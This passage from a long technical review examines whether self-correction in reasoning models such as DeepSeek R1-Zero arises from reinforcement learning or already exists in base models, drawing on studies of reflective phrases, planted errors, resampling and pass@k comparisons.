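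Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and another of the referees, is more sceptical about the reflection. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* he points out that the reward applies to every token of a correct answer, including the dead ends. He calls it strange to train a model on outcomes alone and then "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". He also stresses that the method works only if the base model can already get at least one of its 15 or so attempts right.

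The reward can still reinforce checking if answers with checks are correct more often, so Kambhampati's objection applies most strongly to treating any single "wait" as evidence of a useful process. Leslie (2025) reports that Kambhampati and his colleagues also object to the term "chain of thought" because it implies that the text is comparable to the steps of human reasoning. The DeepSeek team removed some of its anthropomorphic language after comments from the referees, but the published paper still says that the model "learns to rethink using an anthropomorphic tone".

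R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is the supplement's name for the pretrained model. The supplement uses "DeepSeek-V3" for the version that went on to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Science News says that DeepSeek also trained V3 Base "in the traditional supervised manner", which could mislead readers about the origin of R1-Zero's behavior.

### Small models and few examples

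Smaller experiments soon followed DeepSeek's. In a talk, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology researcher He (2025) asked whether long chains of thought and self-reflection would also emerge in a small model with little data. His group's SimpleRL-Zero project applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using only 8,000 maths problems and their answers. The project's blog gave an example of self-reflection from the trained model.

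Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* then found that the base model, before reinforcement learning, also produced an "aha moment" on the same question. The example had looked like a product of training because the blog did not show the base model's answer for comparison.

The group's larger study, *SimpleRL-Zoo*, repeated the exercise with ten base models and found that verification increased with answer length in some models but not in others. Researchers often use length as a stand-in for reflection because it is easy to record, as Ye and colleagues did when they measured search. The growth in R1-Zero's answer length therefore cannot confirm the increase in reflection that the uncorrected word counts suggest.

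### A million answers

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report the most detailed study of reflection during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO for 1,000 steps on each of three tasks: cryptic crossword clues, maths problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a grid to free a car. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on maths for 500 steps. Every 50 steps they sampled eight answers to each test question at four temperatures, which control how random the sampling is, collecting more than a million answers in total.

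They searched these for "reasoning shifts", points where a model drops its first strategy for a different one. An answer first had to contain a verbal cue such as "wait" or "actually". GPT-4o then judged whether the strategy had really changed, and its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. This test is stricter than counting cue words, but it misses changes of strategy that occur without a cue.

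Shifts occurred in 6.3% of answers and did not become more frequent with training. Answers that contained a shift were generally less accurate than those that did not.

| Model and task | Answers with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
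| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also report that, across all three tasks combined, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.6% accurate with a shift and 16.4% accurate without. This comparison exaggerates the harm because about 83% of the model's shifts came from Rush Hour, which it could hardly ever solve with or without one. The maths results are more informative, but they also mix easy and hard problems, and a model may change strategy more often on the hard ones. When the researchers compared answers to the same problem, the gap in maths shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The advantage on crosswords also shrank, to about 3 points, which could be due to chance.

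Even the remaining 8 points do not show that shifts cause errors. Two attempts at the same problem can go differently, and the model has more reason to change course in the one that has gone wrong. To measure the effect of a shift, a researcher would need to compare continuations with and without it, starting from the point in the answer where it occurs.

The study also defines an "aha moment" strictly, so that not every hesitation counts. A problem qualifies at a given stage of training if the model had previously failed it consistently and rarely shifted strategy on it, but now does better in answers with a shift than in its answers overall. This happened in 1.8% of cases. If reinforcement learning had taught these models to solve problems by suddenly changing approach, these moments should have been much more common.

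The study is weaker evidence about R1-Zero. Its training runs were short and raised maths scores only a little, from 31% to 35% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 40% to 48% for Llama 3.1-8B. R1-Zero's run was much longer, and "wait" was still nearly absent early in it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model may have shown no increase in shifts over 1,000 steps because it was too small or because training stopped too soon.

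D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested R1 itself on the 500 maths problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, but their results are hard to use. They write that at most 0.25% of R1's answers contain a shift, but their summary table lists 4.96%. The same table lists R1's accuracy as 54% in answers without a shift, whereas Guo and colleagues report 97.3% on the same benchmark. A gap this large suggests that the test conditions or the strict matching of answers kept R1 from performing normally.

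In the study's last experiment, the researchers asked the trained models each question a second time and added the words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In maths, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. On crosswords, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The model could benefit somewhat from reconsidering its maths answers when prompted, although it seldom did so unprompted and training had not changed that. Counting spontaneous reflection can therefore underestimate what a model can do.

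### Reflection that spoils a correct answer

Losses like those 23,500 also occur when a model reflects spontaneously. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, applied zero RL to the base version of Qwen2.5-32B using DAPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Besides the expected "aha moments", the team saw what it calls "oops moments", in which the model reaches a correct result, then reflects on it unnecessarily and changes it to a wrong one. In one example the model reached 3507, wrote that it would double-check, added conditions about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs" and ended with 15. In another it had the correct answer, 11, but re-examined the problem and settled on 17.

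Qwen Pilot describes the pattern as prevalent, but two chosen examples cannot establish how common it is, just as DeepSeek's single passage cannot establish the value of "aha moments". The two examples do show that a model trained only on correct outcomes can produce the words of self-correction without actually correcting itself.

Training can leave this habit in place, even though an answer that ends in 15 instead of 3507 earns no reward, because the model writes the same "let me double check" whether rechecking helps or hurts. If reconsidering corrects two answers for each one it ruins, roughly the ratio in d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's maths experiment, it raises the average reward. Reinforcement learning should then make the habit more common, along with its failures. Training would remove the failures only if the model could learn to tell in advance when a result needs another look.

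### A starting model that had already learned from R1

Some training records start too late to show where these behaviours came from. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on physics problems. A program checked each answer by running the model's formula on a set of test inputs. Both methods improved the model, but supervised fine-tuning helped mainly on problems like those in its training set, while reinforcement learning carried over better to problems adapted from textbooks and research papers. The paper also analysed the model's chains of thought before and after training to see how its errors changed.

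Woodward and colleagues call their starting model the "base model", but it was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 800,000 examples generated with R1. About 600,000 of those examples contained worked reasoning, so the model had already been trained on many demonstrations of checking and backtracking before the physics training began. The experiment can therefore show whether reinforcement learning changes how often, or on which problems, a model uses these behaviours, but not whether they would have appeared without the demonstrations.

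### What a training record can show about origin

A record of a training run shows when a behaviour became common and what else changed at the time. It can't show that the behaviour began during the run unless it also shows that the starting model lacked it, and DeepSeek's plots are too coarse for that. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers per step, or about two million in its first 4,000 steps. If one in 10,000 had contained "wait", that would be about 200 answers, or one every 20 steps, which is indistinguishable from zero on a plot whose scale runs to 1,400.

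Finer counts would help, but outsiders can rarely make them because, as D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro note, developers seldom release intermediate versions of their reasoning models. However, DeepSeek has published the final weights of R1-Zero and the weights of its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. A researcher could take passages in which R1-Zero corrects itself and calculate the probability the base model assigns to each token, given the text before it. If the probabilities were moderate throughout, amplification would be enough to explain the self-correction. If the decisive tokens were extremely improbable, it would be much more plausible that reinforcement learning had built something new.

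Neither result would identify the documents the base model had learned from. That would require changing the earlier training data, repeating the same reinforcement learning and checking whether the behaviour still develops. DeepSeek could hardly have done this at full scale, since the base model alone cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American. Its Qwen2-Math-7B run came closest, but DeepSeek relied on the base model's release date and did not control its training data.

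## What base models do before any fine-tuning

Training records seldom show what the starting model could already do, so several groups have tested base models directly. Most found some self-correction, but the amount they found depended on the prompt, the phrases they counted and whether the mistake was the model's own.

### Self-reflection at "epoch 0"

In Sea AI Lab's pilot study of February 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for self-reflection in base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama 3 families. They tested the models at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning had begun (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They gave each model 500 problems from the MATH training set and sampled eight answers per problem at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, or 40,000 answers per model. For each model, they used whichever of two prompts it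 followed better, the one DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero or the chat-style one from SimpleRL-Zero.

They then searched the answers for phrases such as "recheck", "try again" and "let's think again". They left out "wait" because a base model may write it without reflecting. Every model family except Llama 3 produced reflective phrases, and the Qwen2.5 models produced them most often. The phrases tended to be more common at higher temperatures. DeepSeek and Kou and colleagues counted "wait", so their figures are hard to compare with these.

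Much of this reflection did not help. Liu and colleagues found four outcomes in answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the model confirmed a correct answer, repaired a wrong one, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one (in one case x = 12 became x = 4), or kept rechecking without reaching a valid answer. They call the last two "superficial self-reflection". In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases appeared in wrong answers.

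That last count may make reflection look worse than it is. If a model gets 70% of its answers wrong and reflects equally often in right and wrong answers, 70% of its reflective phrases will fall in wrong answers even if reflecting does no harm. A single answer in which the model rechecks endlessly also adds many phrases to the total. Comparing answers to the same problem, as d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did, would be fairer.

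Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. Until step 88 the model mainly learned the format, and its answers became shorter. After that it retried more often, and its answers grew longer. Base models already retried, but many of their retries were superficial. Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes this superficial reflection effective, improving a habit the model already has.

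### DeepSeek-V3-Base

A month later, largely the same researchers tested R1-Zero's own starting model in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They again used 500 MATH problems with eight answers each, but applied a stricter test for reflection. An answer counted only if it contained one of 15 phrases, such as "double-check" or "re-examine", and GPT-4o-mini also classified it as showing reflection.

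The second check removed false positives such as "increase k and check again", which was only a step in a search. The phrase list in turn excluded an answer that GPT-4o-mini had flagged, in which the model considered 496, rejected it because it was not a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492. The researchers call this a false positive too, but the model replaced one candidate with another, much like the rectangle solution that went from 4 and 10 to 5 and 8. Their method can therefore miss simple backtracking.

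Counting by question, however, raises the figures, because a question counted as showing self-reflection if at least one of its eight answers did. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of containing self-reflection, 34% of questions would count.

DeepSeek-V3-Base produced what the paper calls a decent amount of self-reflection. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote the stage direction "awkward silence", then "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", before giving a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. The stage direction resembles informal web writing more than a worked solution. This is consistent with the behavior coming from ordinary pretraining text, but one example is not enough to establish that.

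Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero reflect more often on the same problems. The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each question on which it had reflected at least once. On nearly half of these questions, answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without, so reflection still did not reliably indicate a better answer.

The paper also shows that a prompt can easily hide what a base model can do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of the MATH-500 problems when given only the question, 50.6% with Qwen's chat format, and none with R1-Zero's prompt.

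The researchers suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined to their answers, which would make them resemble models that have had supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the model least likely to answer a bare question rather than continue the text, and the researchers consider it nearly a pure base model. Its reflections are therefore better evidence about pretraining than Qwen's, although its web data included some answers written by OpenAI's models.

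### Recovering from planted errors

Counting spontaneous reflection is an imperfect test because a model may rarely need to reflect, or may make different mistakes from other models. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah, Rushton and colleagues at Essential AI supplied the mistakes instead. They gave models a question with a flawed chain of thought that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait," and checked whether the continuation reached the right answer.

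The tests covered 40 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OLMo-2, an open model with versions of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The earliest checkpoint was trained on 38 billion tokens and the latest on about 6 trillion. All 40 came from the first stage of training, so nothing the developers added in mid-training can explain the results.

The flawed reasoning contained either planted errors or the model's own. Another model usually wrote the reasoning with planted errors. On school maths problems, for example, DeepSeek-V3 turned a correct solution into a short program, altered one element, such as the first operation or the last step, and translated the program back into prose. To test models on their own errors, the team used questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly and showed each checkpoint its own wrong answer.

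Shah and colleagues estimated pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, then measured how closely each result correlated with the logarithm of compute. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfectly straight rising line, and 0 would mean no linear trend.

| Task | What the model has to do | Planted errors: reaching the right answer | Own errors: pointing out a mistake | Own errors: reaching the right answer |
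|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | solve 27 kinds of reasoning task | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| CruxEval-I | find an input that gives a program's output | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| CruxEval-O | predict a program's output | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | solve school maths problems | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | solve a cleaned-up version of GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA | answer trivia questions | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

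Recovery from planted errors rose fairly steadily with compute on all six tasks. When the errors were their own, the models increasingly pointed out that something was wrong, but their ability to reach the right answer improved much less consistently. Part of this difference comes from how the questions were selected. The test of the models' own errors used only questions that all checkpoints of a given size had failed, which are the hardest ones. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this left 50 problems from GSM8K-Platinum, compared with 8,223 planted errors.

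The paper's main counts use a low threshold, since one success among thousands of attempts was enough. The model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of task and checkpoint, and corrected at least one of its own errors in 154. The paper also reports that models showed some ability to self-correct in about 64.2% of "task attempts", but this figure is 154 divided by 240, so it is a share of combinations, not attempts.

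To find out what "Wait," contributes, the team compared it on GSM8K-Platinum with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". The accuracy with "Wait," alone closely followed a simple formula:

accuracy = e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is the share of continuations that openly point out an error, B is the accuracy when the prompt admits the mistake, and A is the accuracy with no added text, counting only answers that do not mention an error. With invented values of e = 0.4, B = 0.6 and A = 0.1, the formula gives 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. So "Wait," helps when the model then identifies a mistake, and in those cases it works about as well as telling the model that there is one. The share of continuations that pointed out an error grew with pretraining.

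Some of the recoveries may involve little reflection. The team counted every correct answer as reflection, even if it never mentioned the error, so the count would include a model that ignored the flawed reasoning and solved the problem from scratch. Seven of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks have only two options, so a model can get them right just by rejecting the planted answer. On TriviaQA, the planted material is a misleading passage, and recovering from it mainly requires knowing the fact.

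The base models tended not to correct errors without outside help. When given misleading reasoning, OLMo-2 generally assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer it supported than to the correct one. The difference between the two probabilities shrank during pretraining and was close to zero for some checkpoints of the largest model.

These results are evidence that some reflection is present before reinforcement learning. They give little support to emergence with scale, as Wei and colleagues define it, because recovery grew gradually and began early. After 198 billion tokens, about 5% of its pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model in one case continued the word "Wait," with "we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer. Shah and colleagues do suggest that a model may need a critical level of self-reflection before further training can make it a good reasoner, but they did not test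 this.

The experiment does not show how often a base model would interrupt itself, because the main tests supplied both the mistake and the interruption, "Wait,". Without "Wait,", recovery still improved with pretraining, but mostly in answers that corrected course without mentioning an error.

### The self-correction blind spot

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that the language models of the time could not correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Such a failure could mean that the model is unable to recognise the error, or that it is able to but doesn't.

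Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by placing the same error in different parts of a conversation. In one condition the user's message contains "The answer is 3" after the question 1 + 1. In the other, the same sentence appears as the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The measure compares accuracy in the two conditions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

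A blind spot of 0 means that the model corrects errors equally well in the user's message and in its own reply, and a blind spot of 1 means that it corrects only the user's errors. On altered GSM8K solutions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply, which gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.97.

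Tsui used three sets of errors to test 14 open models without reasoning training and found an average blind spot of 64.5%.

| Errors | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Errors inserted into GSM8K solutions | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Real errors from other models' maths solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

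Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. The models could therefore correct most of these errors, but usually did not start correcting them without the added word.

The setup may exaggerate the problem. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model that has apparently just finished an answer can simply stop, as one did after "The answer is 3". Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. Tsui also tested models on their own uncorrected mistakes. When these were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on how often a model overlooks an error it could have recognised, and is far below what the headline figure might suggest.

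All 14 models had already been fine-tuned, so their blind spot does not show that base models lack self-correction. Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to the fine-tuning data. In ordinary instruction datasets, the median response contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In OpenThoughts3, which collects a reasoning model's answers, the median response contains 170. Fine-tuning on polished answers may even have suppressed a habit that the base models had. Testing this would require a different setup, because a base model has no separate roles for user and assistant.

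Tsui found two mechanisms that affect whether a model corrects itself. The first involves the network's internal record of whose turn it is. Tsui averaged the difference in internal activity between errors in the model's own reply and errors from the user, then subtracted a multiple of it while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed an error in its own reply. This made the activity more like that for a user's error. Accuracy on the GSM8K errors rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9%.

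The word "Wait" works through a different mechanism, since it improved correction a great deal but barely moved the activity in that direction. Tsui thinks this mechanism probably relies on a link, learned in pretraining, between words like "wait" and re-examining the problem. That explanation agrees with the OLMo-2 results, where "Wait," worked on models that had never been fine-tuned.

Light training also reduced the blind spot. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections, and the average blind spot fell by 76.0%. The tests were mostly mathematical, but more than 98% of the traces came from other subjects, so the model had learned a general habit rather than the solutions.

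Part of the reduction in the blind spot comes from lower accuracy on users' errors. On the GSM8K errors, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's reply, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when it was in the user's message. If accuracy on users' errors had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%.

### Changing how the model samples

Researchers can also look for better reasoning in an unchanged model by generating text from it differently. Wang and Zhou (2024) proposed starting several answers, each with a different likely first token, and letting the model complete them. Some of these answers can contain step-by-step reasoning that the model's default answer lacks.

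A later experiment shows that the opening word of an answer can affect accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning, and the trained model began its answers with "Alright". On 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. When the researchers made the base model start with "Alright", it scored 13.2%, which closed about a third of the gap. They needed the trained model to find the word, so the base model could not have supplied this method alone.

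Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, went further and revised the whole answer. They aimed to sample each complete answer in proportion to its base-model probability raised to a power, which they set to 4. This favours answers that are likely as a whole under the model.

Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose, as an invented example, that one answer starts with token A and has probability 0.4, while three answers start with token B and have probability 0.2 each.

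| Method | Chance of starting with A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% |
| Low temperature (each token's probability to the power 4) | 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴) = 16% |
| Whole answers to the power 4 | 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) = 84% |

Sampling at low temperature makes B more likely than A because the probabilities of B's three continuations add up to more. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power makes A more likely instead, since it leads to the single most likely answer.

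Nobody can list all possible answers to calculate these probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate them with a standard statistical procedure:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random earlier position, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The program compares how probable the model finds the old and new versions. It tends to keep the more probable one but sometimes accepts the other.
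4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times, then moves on to the next block.

The procedure never uses the correct answer. It goes back and tries alternatives much as a reasoning model does, but the program controls when this happens, and the final text may contain no backtracking.

On MATH-500, the method came close to reinforcement learning with GRPO.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Resampling | GRPO |
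|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained by resampling. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, resampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%, though the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics. Resampling had its largest advantage with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, scoring 73.2% on HumanEval against 13.4% for GRPO. That model was already instruction-tuned, and GRPO had lowered its score from 21.3%, so the margin mostly reflects a poor training run.

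Resampling takes much more computation than ordinary generation. The model generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as usual, where T is the length of the answer in tokens, N is the number of rewrites per block and B is the number of tokens in a block. With ten rewrites per block, blocks of 192 tokens and an average answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many, and the factor grows with the length of the answer. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the waste to rewriting from random positions, because the choices that matter cluster at a few points where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports comparable accuracy from another procedure that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

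On harder problems the method has done much worse. Zhang and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-4B-Base with answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

| Test | Ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 | Most likely token each time | Resampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |

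Their baseline already used a fairly low temperature, which is one reason the gain on MATH-500 is smaller than Karan and Du's. On AIME, resampling brought no consistent gain, and the share of answers that ended in repetition roughly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Favouring likely answers helps only if the likely answers are right. If a wrong solution is three times as probable as the correct one under the model, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes the wrong solution 81 times as probable.

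Zhang and colleagues let the base model write AIME answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of tokens. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, nearly the trained model's level. This suggests the base model could write most of a good solution if the trained model made a few of the choices.

Few of those choices were words of reflection. In 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about 75% of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary content words, and about 2% were opening or pausing words such as "Alright" and "Wait".

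When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's output wherever a section heading followed a formula, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The same word had helped in experiments by Shah and colleagues and by Tsui, where it always followed an error, whereas this rule also interrupted reasoning that was going well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may improve a model's ability to recognize when its reasoning has gone wrong, which a fixed rule cannot provide.

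## Comparing base and trained models over many samples

A base model that gets a problem wrong on its first attempt may get it right on its hundredth, with no special prompt or sampling procedure. Several groups have therefore compared base models with their trained versions over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If the base model solves a problem in any of these attempts, reinforcement learning may only have made the correct solution more likely, but training may have added something the base model lacked if only the trained model solves it.

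### The argument from pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice researchers draw a larger number of answers, n, count the c correct ones and calculate how often a random selection of k would include one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

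Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one correct answer out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or one half.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model has a 1% chance per sample of solving each problem in a test. After training, the model has a 60% chance per sample on 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
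|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 48% |
| 8 | 8% | 80% |
| 64 | 47% | 80% |
| 160 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 92% | 80% |

The curves cross near k = 160. The trained model is 48 times as accurate on a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve a fifth of the problems. Training can have this effect because probabilities add up to one, so making some answers more likely makes others less likely, and because an update on one problem also changes what the model writes on others.

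The argument only concerns whether the models solve the problems. A base model may solve by straightforward calculation a problem that the trained model solves by backtracking, so crossing curves alone do not show that the base model could already backtrack. Showing that requires reading the answers.

### Where the curves cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. They tested zero-RL versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models on six sets of maths problems. They drew 1,024 answers per problem on the small competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and mostly 128 on the others. The base models got the same prompt as the trained ones and no worked examples, which probably held them back.

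The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, Qwen2.5-32B was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, also lost their large initial leads on AIME 2024 as k increased.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and watched pass@256 as the run went on.

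| GRPO steps | New competition problems, pass@1 | New competition problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

As training continued, single-attempt accuracy rose while the share of problems the model could solve at least once in many attempts shrank. At step 150, however, the trained model still solved slightly more MATH-500 problems than the base model with 256 attempts at each (k = 256), as did models trained with five other algorithms, by margins of one to six problems out of 500.

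Lists of the problems each model solved support the same conclusion. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model did not solve. The results on programming and on maths with images are weaker evidence about pretraining, because those starting models had already been fine-tuned.

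Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model's answers, had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. This result is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve. It also fits the view that new reasoning comes from data, although R1's solutions may have taught the smaller model mathematics as well as habits of checking.

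Yue and colleagues then measured how likely the trained model's answers were under the base model. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, and found that the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the base model's own most typical answers. They conclude that the reasoning paths were already present in the base model. The test covered only two AIME problems, and an average can hide a few unlikely tokens that matter. If a model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is still only 1.19, but the chance of sampling all ten is 1 in 10³⁰.

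Their printed examples bear more directly on self-correction. In one, Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with no fine-tuning, twice rejects a failed calculation and starts again. The researchers picked this answer from 2,048 samples for an AIME problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model first gets −88/3 residents, writes that the number cannot be negative, looks for the error and tries again. Its second attempt ends in the equation 900 = 1924, which it rejects as untrue, and its third gives 73, the right answer.

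### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The same example shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a solution. Yue and colleagues present it as a correct chain of thought, and its final formula is right. But the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1924 instead of 2024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Its final answer of 73 is still correct because it subtracts one sum from the other, which cancels the two mistakes.

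A model is more likely to guess the right answer when it gets more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that a model could guess, the figures were 5 of 6 (leaving out one unclear case) and 4 of 6. The samples are small, and the cancelling errors suggest that even a careful reader can judge solutions too generously.

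In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the objection much further. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B at up to 1,024 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

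Wen and colleagues found, as Yue and colleagues had, that the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead at every K on AIME 2024 and on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training cutoff. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model needed only a few attempts, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suspect that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too unlike the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

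The main weakness of this comparison is the automatic judge. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 50 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly approves 1% of faulty solutions. The base model would then have about a 40% chance of being wrongly credited with a sound solution. That error helps the base model, so it cannot explain the trained model's lead. The lead could be explained by the judge rejecting valid solutions more often when the base model wrote them.

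The curves also crossed on programming problems, and lucky guesses cannot explain that result because an answer has to pass a whole set of tests.

Wen and colleagues add a proof of why a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let sound reasoning lead to a correct answer with probability α and unsound reasoning with a lower probability β, and let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In a large GRPO group with reward standard deviation σ, the average advantages are:

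- sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
- unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

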